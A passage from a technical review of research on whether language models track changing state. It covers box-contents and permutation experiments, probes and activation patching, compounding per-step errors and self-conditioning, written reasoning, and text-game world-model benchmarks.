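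$$\text{restoration} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{altered}}}{D_{\text{original}} - D_{\text{altered}}}$$

Here *D* is the log-probability of the original answer minus that of the altered answer. A value of 1 means that the patch fully restored the answer, and 0 means that it had no effect. Each method predicts a different pattern:

| Method | Probe for the arrangement | Probe for parity | Tokens to overwrite in order to restore the answer |
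|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Improves steadily with depth | Improves steadily, or not at all | One more with each layer |
| Parallel | Perfect after a few layers | Perfect after a few layers | Only the start in early layers, then the whole sequence |
| Associative | Readable steps double with each layer | Improves with the arrangement, or not at all | Number doubles with each layer |
| Parity-associative | Readable steps double with each layer | Perfect after a few layers | Number doubles for half the effect; the whole sequence for the full effect |

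Some models matched the associative pattern and others matched the parity-associative pattern. Probing and patching agreed on which pattern each model matched. Li, Guo and Andreas found no sign of the sequential method, or of the fully parallel method even with three objects, where it would have worked. Models whose training differed only in the order of the data sometimes matched different patterns.

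Models using either method were almost perfect up to about the length of their training sequences and much worse beyond it, but the associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences. The parity-associative models kept getting the parity right at lengths where they no longer got the arrangement right. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn the associative method, while models that started untrained tended to learn the parity-associative one. First training a model to predict parity also led it to learn the parity-associative method.

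Li, Guo and Andreas caution that a model could match one of these patterns without using exactly that algorithm. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a transformer can learn to have an up-to-date state available at every step of a sequence. This model had to, because it was trained to output the arrangement after each permutation. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether a general-purpose model does anything similar when it reads ordinary language.

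### What larger models do with the boxes

Tang and colleagues looked for a running state in models without special training for the task. They mainly studied Code Llama 13B and ran further tests on Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 2B. They reworded the boxes task to put each object before its box number, as in "The apple is in Box 0", so that a model could not find the starting contents by simple copying. The prompt contained no solved examples and ended with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the".

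If the model had built up a picture of all seven boxes, its activations at the final "the" might contain the location of every object. Tang and colleagues trained 100 probes at each layer, one per object, to choose between the seven boxes and "not present". For objects that the text mentioned, accuracy stayed below 0.3 at every layer, compared with about 0.12 by chance. Another 100 probes, trained on the easier task of detecting whether an object was in the queried box, came close to 0.9. Further probes detected with high accuracy whether the text had mentioned an object. The researchers found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 70B.

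The 0.9 figure makes the queried-box probes look better than they are. Tang and colleagues put chance at 0.5, but most objects in a prompt are in the other six boxes, so a probe that always answered "no" would usually be right. Their appendix gives more informative numbers for Code Llama. The probes detected 63% of the objects in the queried box (recall), and 57% of the objects they placed there were actually there (precision).

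Because the model might have kept its running state somewhere other than the last word, Tang and colleagues also trained probes on the box number in each operation, to see whether the model had updated the contents of that box by then.

| Where the probe read the activations | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 13B, final word of the question | 89% | 63% | 57% |
| Code Llama 13B, box number in an operation | 88% | 29% | 13% |
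| Llama 3.1 70B, box number in an operation | 85% | 51% | 15% |

Recall and precision show that in Code Llama, information about the contents becomes much easier to read once the question has named a box. Accuracy alone doesn't show this difference because it is similar at both points.

The models could still have worked through the operations one by one in successive layers after reading the question. If so, probes for the queried box's earlier contents should have done best in earlier layers, and probes for its final contents in later ones. Tang and colleagues found no such order. They conclude that the models collect the relevant sentences in parallel when they reach the question, rather than updating a state as they read.

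This conclusion has two weaknesses. The probes were linear, so they could detect only information stored as a weighted sum of activations and would have missed a state stored in a more complicated form. The models also did badly with this prompt. With empty boxes excluded, Code Llama gave the full contents correctly in 12.6% of cases after one operation on the queried box and in 2.4% after seven. A model that tracks so poorly may well have no running state. Llama 3.1 70B scored 28.8% and 26.4%, with empty boxes included, but 91.3% and 57.3% when the prompt contained two solved examples. The location probes used the prompt without examples, so they don't show what the model does when it tracks well. The comparison across layers is more convincing because it used only questions that the models had answered correctly.

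### How a model removes an object

Tang and colleagues then examined the individual operations, mostly in Code Llama. They found that the model processes putting an object into a box much as it processes the description of the starting contents. Some attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, link the object to the number of its box. When the question repeats that number, other heads attend to its earlier mention and pass on the object's position in the text. A last group copies the object from that position into the answer.

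Removal works differently. The researchers compared the model's score for an object in two versions of a prompt, with and without a sentence that removes that object. Adding the sentence raised the scores of most objects in the prompt, but the removed object gained less than the others, so its score fell relative to theirs. The same happened, to a smaller degree, when the sentence removed the object from a box that the question did not ask about.

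The researchers suspected that the model attaches a removal tag somewhere in the sentence. In "Remove the jar from Box 2", probes could detect such a tag on both the object's name and the box number. To find out which one mattered, the researchers erased the information that the probes relied on from the activations. The jar reappeared in the answer when they erased this information on the object's name in the early layers, but it stayed missing when they did so on the box number. The model therefore acts on a tag that means "the jar is gone" rather than "the jar is gone from Box 2".

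This makes no difference in the original boxes task. Every object there exists only once, so an object taken out of one box and not put in another is in no box. Training on code does not seem to be responsible for the method. Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, which Tang and colleagues class as models without code pretraining, showed the same relative fall for objects removed from other boxes.

A global tag should cause errors in situations that the original task never includes. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 prompts for each of three such situations. The failure rate in the table is the share of prompts in which the model wrongly treated the object as gone everywhere. The repair rate is the share of those failures that they corrected by erasing the tag at the single best layer.

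| Situation | Example | Failures, 13B | Failures, 70B | Repaired, 13B | Repaired, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from a box that does not hold the object | The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Same kind of object in two boxes | Box 0 and Box 3 each hold a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
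| Object removed and then put back | Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The two pills are the cleanest test because removing one of them is an ordinary instruction, yet the 70B model lost track of the other in about a quarter of cases. An instruction to remove a hat from a box that does not contain it is odd, and a reader might assume that the writer had confused the box numbers and wanted the hat gone. File systems contain many duplicates like the pills. A project may have a `config.json` in several folders, and an agent that deletes one copy needs to remember that the others still exist. The box experiments do not show whether agents make this mistake with files.

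The repairs support the explanation, since erasing the tag should have had little effect if something else had caused the errors. They worked least well for the 13B model when an object returned. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model also has to order the removal and the return correctly, and that erasing a tag does not help with this. The 50% for the 70B model means little, because the model failed on only about three of its 300 prompts. It evidently has some way to handle returning objects, so it cannot rely on the tag alone.

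### Why the two experiments disagree

Li, Guo and Andreas found models that combine changes into a state for every step, while Tang and colleagues found models that don't. Tang and colleagues suspect that the wording of the task explains most of the difference. In the boxes task, the text names each object, and each operation names the objects it affects, so a model can find the relevant names and decide which to leave out. A permutation mentions only positions, so the model has to know where object A is at that moment to know what a swap does to it.

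The explanation is plausible. A model that works by collecting names would have trouble with operations that move "the contents" of a box without naming them, as text-davinci-003 did. But the experiments also differed in their training. Li, Guo and Andreas trained their models to report the state after every step, while Tang and colleagues used models that had learned only from general text and code. Finding out which difference matters more would require an experiment that changes one and keeps the other fixed, for example by training a model to report the contents of the boxes after each operation.

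Neither result conflicts with the theory. Llama 3.1 70B has many more layers than it needs to combine twelve operations, but having enough layers doesn't guarantee that a network will learn to combine them. Collecting names works for most of the text a model sees in training, and may be easier to learn.

### Information that a probe can read and the model does not use

Earlier work seemed to show that language models keep track of the world they read about. In 2021 Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas trained probes on two language models, T5 and BART, that had processed stories about beakers of coloured liquid and transcripts of text games. Fagnou and colleagues summarise the study as concluding that the models' internal representations of entity states were structured and easy to interpret. Kim and Schuster's later reanalysis of the beaker stories weakens this conclusion.

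The better-known example is Othello-GPT, a small GPT model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on records of the board game Othello. The model received only lists of moves, but probes could recover the positions of the pieces from its activations. When the researchers edited the board represented in those activations, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board. Probes alone could not have shown this effect.

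Tracking state was more useful in Othello-GPT's training than in the boxes models' training. Othello-GPT had to predict a move at every step, and whether a move is legal depends on pieces all over the board, so an up-to-date representation of the board always helped. In ordinary text, the next word rarely depends on the contents of seven boxes at once. Tang and colleagues mention a similar idea from other research, that pretraining does little to make a model learn information that the immediate task doesn't need. Evidence from a model trained on one game is therefore a poor guide to what a general-purpose model does with a long record of commands.

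A model may not use the information that a probe finds in it. For example, probes read the removal tag on the box number more accurately than the tag on the object's name, and the box-number tag is more useful because it identifies the box. Yet erasing it did not bring the removed object back into the model's answers. A monitoring tool that relied on this probe would report that the model represented which box the object had left, even though the model's answers depended on less specific information.

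This can happen because a probe is itself a trained classifier. A transformer's activations contain much information about the text, some of it in separate pieces, and a probe can learn to combine the pieces even if the model never does. Researchers use simple linear probes to limit this risk, but these probes miss information that the model stores in a more complex form. Patching and erasing test more directly whether the model uses the information, since they change an activation and measure the effect on the output. Mouseli and Moayedi found a similar gap, without using a probe, between their file-moving agent's answers and its actions.

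The boxes results suggest one reason an agent might overlook a contradiction, though this is an inference that none of these experiments tested. In the three-file example, `cat` prints version 2 when the agent should expect version 3. A model that kept a running state would already have "version 3" stored to compare with the output. If it instead works out a file's contents only when they are needed, it would have to reconstruct that expectation from the history while reading the output, and the prompt contains no instruction to do so.

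Wang and colleagues measured a model's beliefs in ALFWorld before the observation arrived by appending a question to the prompt. This doesn't prove that the model already had an expectation at that point, because the question itself may have caused it to work out the answer. Probing the activations at the end of the action, with no question in the prompt, would be a better test.

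## Sequence length, model size and written reasoning

An agent that handles each change well can still lose track over a long run, because small chances of error accumulate. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it gets *t* steps in a row right with probability *p*ᵗ. At 99% per step, that comes to about 37% for 100 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the calculation around to find the number of steps at which the chance of a flawless run falls to *s*:

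$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | Chance of 100 flawless steps | Steps at which a flawless run becomes a coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 95% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |

The models in the last two rows differ by less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, but one can work ten times as long as the other. Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

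The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, that one mistake does not affect the chance of the next, and that the model never corrects itself. The last assumption suits a running total, where a mistake stays until something corrects it, better than a light that each update sets to on or off.

Three claims about what improves state tracking are easy to confuse: that larger models track state for longer, that writing out the intermediate states helps, and that training a model to reason helps beyond the writing itself. Many comparisons change two or three of these factors at once. Developers train reasoning-trained models, usually by rewarding successful attempts (reinforcement learning), to write long reasoning before they answer.

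### A running total, one word at a time

Sinha and colleagues gave each model a list of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn they named one word, and the model had to reply with the total so far. If they named "alarm" (88), "coach" (−31), "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32) in that order, the correct replies were 88, 57, −7 and −39. Each turn takes only one lookup and one addition, because the previous total is in the conversation. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge.

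The researchers scored the replies in two ways. Turn accuracy measures whether a reply follows correctly from the previous one, even if the previous one was wrong. Task accuracy measures whether every reply so far has been right. A model that answered 88, 67, 3 and −29 would get three of the four turns right but fail the task from the second turn onwards.

The tests covered Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, all answering without written reasoning. Every model except the two smallest was almost perfect on the first turn. But the best model, Qwen3 32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in less than half of its attempts. If a model's accuracy were the same on every turn, it would have to be about 95.5% or lower to produce that result.

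Sinha and colleagues tested the parts of the task separately to find where models fail. Models looked up values and added two numbers almost perfectly, even over many turns. When models were given each number and only had to add it to their own running total, they were more accurate than in the full task, but their accuracy still declined slowly. The researchers conclude that the main difficulty is keeping the total up to date, especially when the model must also look up values. However, the total typically reaches several hundred after 100 turns, so harder sums could explain part of the decline unless the addition test used numbers that large.

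### Mistakes that make further mistakes more likely

Turn accuracy fell as the conversations went on, though it would have stayed level if every turn were an independent lookup and addition. The growing length of the text or the model's own mistakes in it could have caused the decline. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues wrote the earlier replies themselves, with a chosen proportion of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Any decline from the first turn after a fully correct history is due to length, and any further decline after an equally long history with errors is due to the errors.

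Smaller models lost accuracy even when the history contained no errors, while three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) remained almost perfect. But the large models also lost accuracy when the history contained errors, and lost more as the errors became more frequent. This effect is called self-conditioning, because a model's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely when they remain in its context. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a series of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total.

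Self-conditioning breaks the independence assumption, but it does not change the chance of a flawless run because it begins only after the first mistake. A model that was 99% accurate until its first mistake and 90% accurate afterwards would still have a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without error. However, its average number of mistakes would rise from 1 to 4.3, and runs with any mistakes would contain nearly seven on average instead of 1.6. An agent with this pattern would more often have several false beliefs at once.

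Showing the models only the most recent turns reduced the effect. This works for a running total because the latest total is the only earlier information needed for the next step, but an agent may later need the observations it discards. Asking the models to check their previous total in every turn helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but it filled their context windows sooner. The Qwen3 models, with reasoning mode on, hardly changed and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

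Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in 48% of the failures in ALFWorld, the simulated household, 33% in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 20% in GAIA, a set of questions that require tools. These figures are weak evidence, because without a controlled history it is impossible to tell whether the early mistakes caused the later ones or the task was too hard from the start.

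### Following the rules of a state machine

*The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) applied the same two scores to a task without arithmetic. The prompt lists all the rules of a finite-state machine, for example that the action "red" moves it from the state "cat" to the state "desk". The words are unrelated, so a model cannot guess the rules from the words' meanings. In each turn, the model receives an action and must name the new state.

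With four states and five actions, larger Qwen models had higher turn and task accuracy. Qwen3-235B did far better than the rest, but its task accuracy was only about 50%. In the smaller models, turn accuracy also fell over time, which Samiei and colleagues attribute to self-conditioning. They did not control the errors in the history, so the length of the conversation could also have caused the decline.

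They then compared two machines with 80 rules each. On the machine with 40 states and two actions, Gemini 2.5 Flash still had perfect task accuracy after 50 steps. On the machine with two states and 40 actions, its task accuracy fell to about 50%. By the compounding formula, 98.6% accuracy per step would produce that result, so a small difference in accuracy per step can account for a large difference in task accuracy.

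Samiei and colleagues think the second machine is harder because the model has to find one rule among 40 that begin with the same state. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the action alone narrows the 80 rules to two, just as the state alone does in the other machine. The model may find those two rules easily and then choose the wrong one because it has lost track of its current state. The experiment cannot show whether the model failed to find the right rule or was wrong about its current state.

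### Many updates and a single answer

In both of these tasks, the model writes down the current state after every change. Many commands leave an agent no such record. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model must apply several updates before it writes anything in *WMIP*. In one item, Leo has 15 points, James 18 and Carol 15. Carol gives Leo 2 points, then Leo loses 2 and later 3 more. The model must give Leo's final score, which is 12.

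The main test has 60 such items with three, five or seven updates. Models are prompted for the final number only. Replies are limited to 16 tokens and count as correct only if they contain exactly one whole number. The 18 models range from Granite 4.0 with 350 million parameters to GPT-5.2. None came out in 2026, and none ran in a reasoning mode.

The models answered 84.9% of single-step arithmetic questions correctly, but only 31.7% of the main items. Accuracy fell from 44.4% with three updates to 0.8% with 100. From 50 updates on, no model got more than two items in 20 right. Accuracy also fell as more updates affected the person in question, from 52.4% with one such update to 18.2% with four or more.

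The order of the updates doesn't matter here, because each answer is a starting value plus a list of gains and losses. Adding a longer list of numbers does not require more layers, so these failures reflect what the models have learned to do, not a limit of the transformer design. The kind of update again affected accuracy, which was 90% when each update assigned a new colour, place or status. Some errors had little to do with adding. In a control test, nine of the models gave 95 properly formatted answers about a person whom no update had changed anything about, and 86 were wrong.

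Two newer studies suggest that prompt length does not explain the lower accuracy on long sequences of updates, even though more updates make prompts longer. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) tests a model that chooses an answer in a single pass. The model found every individual update it was asked about, in texts of up to 20,000 tokens. But its accuracy on a user's current state dropped as soon as there were two updates, and was between 53% and 80% at 16. Of its 145 wrong answers, 134 gave an earlier state of the same user. In *DSV-Mem* (2026), a test of agents' memory, accuracy stayed between 45.3% and 48.3% when up to 96,000 tokens of irrelevant material were added, but generally fell as the number of updates grew.

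### What the size comparisons hold fixed

The table shows how many of the 60 main WMIP items each selected model answered correctly. "Cut off" is the number of replies that reached the 16-token limit. The next column gives results for the same prompt with a 512-token limit, and the last gives results for a prompt that asks the model to reason step by step, also with a 512-token limit. In the last two columns, only the final number in each reply counts as the answer.

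| Model | Correct, 16 tokens | Cut off | Correct, 512 tokens | Correct, steps requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 350M | 5 | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 15 | 2 | 16 | 54 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0 | 15 | 5 | 19 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11 | 0 | 11 | 57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31 | 1 | 35 | 60 |
| Falcon3 1B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 21 |
| Falcon3 3B | 2 | 54 | 55 | 59 |
| Falcon3 7B | 17 | 0 | 17 | 60 |
| Falcon3 10B | 20 | 0 | 20 | 60 |
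| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39 | 0 | 39 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 | 45 | 60 | 60 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56 | 0 | 56 | 60 |

Hou and colleagues compared neighbouring sizes within the Granite, Llama and Falcon families. The larger model scored higher in five of six pairs and tied in the other. Two of the pairs mix model generations, so newer training methods or data could explain a difference in their scores. Two more include Falcon3 3B, which hit the token limit on 54 of its 60 replies. The other Falcon3 models give the clearest sign of an effect of size. They belong to one generation, the limit cut off none of their replies, and they scored 2, 17 and 20 at 1, 7 and 10 billion parameters.

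The token limit also means these scores can't be used to rank the Claude models. Haiku, the smallest, scored 39, Opus 14 and Sonnet 0, but Sonnet reached the limit on every item and Opus on 45. With the longer limit and the same prompt, both answered all 60 correctly. Their low scores show that they did not reply with only a number when told to, but don't measure how well they would have tracked the points if they had.

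Sinha and colleagues provide a better test of size. They tested two model families, each from a single generation. All the models larger than 4 billion parameters had near-perfect accuracy on the first turn, and format errors were mostly uncommon. In both families, the larger models completed more turns. Developers may train small and large models somewhat differently, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of parameter count, but the claim that larger models complete more turns is well supported. Larger models make their first mistake later, but they still self-condition, meaning that they are more likely to make a mistake once they have already made one.

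The broadest evidence on models released in 2026 comes from Dai and Fan's *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), which measured how many identical items a model can count, such as a row of the letter "a" separated by commas. A model's counting capacity is the length up to which it gives the exact number more often than not. Among 205 models, including Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, the median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Capacity rose with total parameter count among the 103 models whose size is public (a rank correlation of 0.69). This comparison spans developers and generations, so it controls for much less than the one within Qwen3.

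Newer models do not always perform better. Four versions of Claude Opus, from 4 to 4.6, had counting capacities near 600, but later versions had capacities between 133 and 179. Dai and Fan warn that two scans of the same model can differ by 20 to 30%, but this drop is much larger than that. However, counting identical symbols is an artificial task that agents rarely face in this form.

### Writing the steps down

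The effect of written steps is easier to isolate, because researchers can give the same model the same questions with and without them. When Hou and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, accuracy on the main items rose from 31.7% to 88.0%, and all 18 models improved. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 answered 57 of the 60 items correctly with written steps, one more than GPT-5.2 did without them.

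Hou and colleagues changed the scoring rule, the limit on reply length and the instructions, and measured the effect of each change separately. Accepting the last number in the original replies raised the total from 342 to 355 correct answers out of 1,080. The longer limit raised it to 550, largely because models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 then had room to write out steps without being asked. The new instructions raised it to 950, or 88.0%. They did not test written steps on the longer sequences, so the 88.0% applies only to sequences of three to seven updates.

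Dai and Fan made a similar comparison using models with a reasoning mode that users can switch on and off. The models had to track four objects through a series of swaps, a task in which the order of updates matters. With reasoning on, 12 of 13 models could handle more swaps, and the median gain was 4.6-fold. Each model's size, training and task were the same in both conditions, so this is strong evidence that reasoning before answering helps.

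They also examined how one model, Gemma 4 26B, reasons. They gave it a history of two swaps and replaced its internal activations at the last swap with those from a different history, leaving the text unchanged. When the model had to answer at once, it often gave the object locations from the other history. The researchers then switched reasoning on for 40 histories in which this had happened. In 38 of the 39 complete replies, the model placed the object correctly because it restated the starting positions and applied both swaps again. Written reasoning can therefore replace a false internal state with one rebuilt from the text, but it could not do this after a silent failure, which leaves no trace in the text.

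Counting is the exception. Across 77 models tested with reasoning on and off, turning it on produced a median change of zero in counting capacity, although the median model wrote 224 times as many tokens. Dai and Fan explain that a note such as "40 so far" helps little if the model cannot find the fortieth item again among identical ones. Most commands in an agent's history differ enough for the model to keep its place, but it might lose its place in a log of several hundred identical retries.

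The benefit of written reasoning comes from doing the steps in sequence, not just from producing more text. When Sinha and colleagues took many direct answers from Gemma 3 12B and chose the most common one, using about as many tokens in total as written reasoning would have taken, the gain was only marginal.

Writing out steps can also make a model more sensitive to disruption. In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) trained versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve equations. Some wrote out the current equation after every operation, others less often or never. Versions that wrote it more often were more accurate. The researchers then replaced some of the model's operations with random ones, such as adding 5 to both sides, which the model could undo in the next step. When they raised the chance of a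 replacement from 20% to 30%, the version that wrote every equation gave 43% fewer correct answers, while the version that wrote none gave 10% fewer.

Nadgir and colleagues explain that a model trained on frequent written states learns to rely on the latest one and tends to carry any error in it forward. They recommend writing the state at moderate intervals, though the evidence so far comes from one small model. An agent that keeps a written summary of its files faces the same trade-off. It doesn't have to work through the whole history, but an error in the summary may affect every later step.

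Written steps may also fail on sequences longer than those in training. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (Amos, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) compares written steps with a design that updates its state while it reads. The model processes the text in small chunks. After each chunk, a small added network writes a short thought, such as "tails" after a sentence about flipping a coin. A second network compresses the thought into a list of numbers, which the model adds to its activations for the next chunk. The thought never becomes part of the prompt. During training, the researchers supplied the correct thought for each chunk, which let the model process all the chunks in parallel.

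The experiments used two tasks, one with a single state that flips back and forth and one with several numeric variables that affect each other. Every version started from the same half-billion-parameter model and was trained until it was perfect on sequences of up to 10, 20 or 40 updates. The test sequences ranged from that length up to 100 updates. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Method | Flips, trained to 10 | 20 | 40 | Variables, trained to 10 | 20 | 40 |
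|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 54.67 | 57.50 | 59.60 | 2.15 | 2.17 | 2.19 |
| Written reasoning after reading | 12.35 | 38.12 | 64.38 | 6.78 | 35.45 | 87.75 |
| State updated while reading | 98.37 | 99.02 | 100.00 | 33.76 | 87.23 | 97.71 |

Guessing gives 50% on the flipping task, so the 12.35% for written reasoning suggests that the written chain often broke down completely on longer sequences. The design that updates while reading did much better, but it also had more help in training, because the researchers had marked where in the text each step belonged. The model with ordinary written reasoning had to find the next update by itself. The experiment used a very small model and artificial tasks, so it is weak evidence about large models, whose training includes far more varied reasoning.

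### Does training to reason add anything?

Sinha and colleagues measured how written reasoning affects self-conditioning, the tendency of a model to make more errors when its history already contains errors. When they ran the Qwen3 models in reasoning mode, accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same however many errors the history contained, even when every earlier answer was wrong. When Gemma 3 models wrote out their steps only because they were prompted to, their accuracy still fell as errors in the history became more frequent.

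The two groups differ in more than their training. They come from different developers, and the programs removed Qwen3's reasoning from previous turns but kept Gemma 3's, because without it Gemma 3 copied the short answers in its history and stopped reasoning. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the result. Reinforcement learning may have made the Qwen3 models less likely to continue a text in its existing pattern, or removing the old reasoning may have reduced the influence of earlier turns. Ordinary models also improved when they could see fewer past turns, which gives some support to the second explanation. Neither explanation has been tested with the other factor held fixed.

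Samiei and colleagues found that accuracy collapsed when a model had to apply two actions in one turn, and recovered much of the loss when the model could reason first. This is evidence that writing out steps helps, but it cannot show what the training contributed. They claim in their introduction that reasoning does not prevent the collapse on more complex machines, which is hard to reconcile with the large improvement in this experiment.

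Sinha and colleagues also tested how many words each model could add up at once with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, answering directly, could not handle more than six. Among reasoning-trained models, DeepSeek-R1 handled more than 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, Grok 4 384, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176. These models all date from 2025, so the figures don't show what current frontier models can do.

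Writing out steps accounts for part of that gap, since ordinary models also handled much longer lists when they could reason first. The reasoning-trained models handled the longest lists, as expected if the training helps. DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning version, R1, are the closest to a matched pair, but R1 differs from V3 answering directly in both its training and its use of written steps. Even if V3 writes its steps, R1 may do better partly because it writes more of them. Separating the effect of training from that of writing would require comparing the same base model with and without reasoning training, with both versions writing out their steps at similar length.

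## Predicting the next state in text games and simulated environments

The boxes task and the points game state every change explicitly, such as the glass moving to Box 4 or Leo losing 2 points. A command such as `turn on sink` doesn't state its effects, so to keep its believed state correct, an agent has to know both the previous state and how the environment responds to the command.

Text games are a good place to test whether a model can predict the next state of its environment. The player types short commands and reads a description of the result, much as an agent does in a shell. The game engine stores the location and properties of every object, including those the player cannot see, so researchers can check a predicted state against the actual one.

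Researchers have used text games in two ways. Some give a model a state and an action and ask it to predict the next state. A model that makes such predictions is called a world model. Other researchers let the model play and record its score. Playing also requires exploring, choosing goals and planning how to reach them, so a low score doesn't show that the model lost track of the state.

### One command, two kinds of change

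In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) used 31 small text games to test predictions of single state transitions. Each game covers everyday or scientific knowledge, such as mixing paint or controlling the temperature of bathwater. The researchers made the games print their complete state after every move and collected 76,369 transitions by trying every valid action on or next to a winning run.

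In their main example, the player turns on a sink that has a cup in it:

| Object | Before | Direct effect of the action | What the environment then does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | off | **on** | on |
| Cup in the sink | empty | empty | **full of water** |
| Stove | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

They write the two steps as separate functions:

$$s^{\text{act}}_{t+1} = F_{\text{act}}(c, s_t, a_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = F_{\text{env}}(c, s^{\text{act}}_{t+1})$$

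Here *s* is the state, *a* the action and *c* a text that explains the game and its rules. The command mentions only the sink, so a model that stopped after the first step would predict that the cup was still empty. Some changes of the second kind don't need a new command: an object on a hot stove gets warmer every turn, whatever the player does. Files can change indirectly like the cup, as when saving a document causes a synchronisation program to overwrite a copy in another folder.

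The researchers tested GPT-4 on 2,954 transitions. For each type of command, they chose up to ten that changed the state and ten that did not. The table gives the percentage of state-changing transitions that GPT-4 predicted correctly. The first number in each cell is for when GPT-4 wrote out the full state, and the second is for when it listed only the changes.

| Rules in the prompt | Both steps together | Direct effect of the action | Environment's own change |
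|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-4 | 59.0 / 59.5 | 76.1 / 75.2 | 44.1 / 49.7 |
| Written by a person | 59.9 / 51.6 | 77.1 / 68.4 | 38.6 / 22.2 |
| None | 54.1 / 52.2 | 70.8 / 67.7 | 24.4 / 22.3 |

GPT-4 predicted at most 77.1% of direct effects and 49.7% of the environment's own changes, but these figures come from different conditions. With the same human-written rules and full states, the gap is wider, at 77.1% against 38.6%.

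GPT-4 predicted simple on/off properties well. Most of its errors involved values that required arithmetic, common sense or science, such as temperatures or a camera's aperture. When it had to predict a command's direct effect and the environment's own changes together, it also failed to update some properties that it had updated correctly when asked only about the environment's own changes. Predicting the direct effect apparently interfered with predicting the other changes.

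Four of the researchers also did the task, on the five games where GPT-4 had done worst on direct effects. They got 80% right, against 49% for GPT-4. The 49% mostly reflects the sampling, because they had picked items so that GPT-4 would be right on about half of them where possible. The comparison shows that people can predict many transitions that GPT-4 got wrong, but not how large the gap would be on a random sample or for people who had not helped to write the paper.

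Wang, Todd and colleagues calculated that, with 59.9% accuracy per step, accuracy would fall below 1% after ten steps (0.599¹⁰ is about 0.006). This assumes that every step changes the state, that errors are independent and that nothing corrects them. They did not measure a ten-step run, since GPT-4 received the true current state before every prediction.

### Training on transitions

GPT-4 had no special training for these games. In *RLVR-World*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on the same dataset. They first trained it to imitate answers from the larger model DeepSeek-R1, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct predictions, with either a right-or-wrong reward or one adapted to the task.

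| Model | State unchanged | State changed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.98% | 0.08% | 7.11% |
| After imitation | 38.88% | 24.21% | 32.87% |
| Plus simple reward | 73.57% | 33.14% | 57.01% |
| Plus adapted reward | 83.66% | 33.80% | 63.24% |
| GPT-4 | 73.90% | 51.60% | 64.76% |

Wu and colleagues write that their small model rivals GPT-4's overall performance but still falls short on changed states. The overall figure is a poor measure of state tracking because, judging from the scores, about 59% of the test transitions leave the state unchanged. A program that always repeated the current state would therefore score about 59%, higher than the model with the simple reward, without predicting a single change. Reinforcement learning with the adapted reward added 45 percentage points on unchanged states but fewer than 10 on changed ones. The table also uses a weaker condition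 for GPT-4, which had reached 59.9% on changed states when it wrote them out in full.

Recognising that a command will do nothing is still useful to an agent, but the harder part of prediction improved much less, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the model's small size. Their second experiment avoids the problem by scoring only the changes on a web page after a click or other action. Reinforcement learning raised the score, which penalises both missed and invented changes, from 49.9% to 65.1%. When a web agent used the predictions to choose between actions, its success rate rose from 12.1% to 14.3%.

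Larger models trained on more data do far better, at least in small worlds. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to predict the text that an environment returns after each action. They used 40,000 recorded runs each from ALFWorld, ScienceWorld (elementary science tasks) and TextWorld (computer-generated adventure games), and 70,000 from the simulated shop WebShop. The table shows the percentage of predictions that exactly matched the environment's response.

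| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no examples | 35.09 | 13.06 | 9.20 | 46.12 |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67.13 | 49.44 | 44.27 | 65.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 64.73 | 56.83 | 17.70 | 58.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77.04 | 73.08 | 49.12 | 56.65 |
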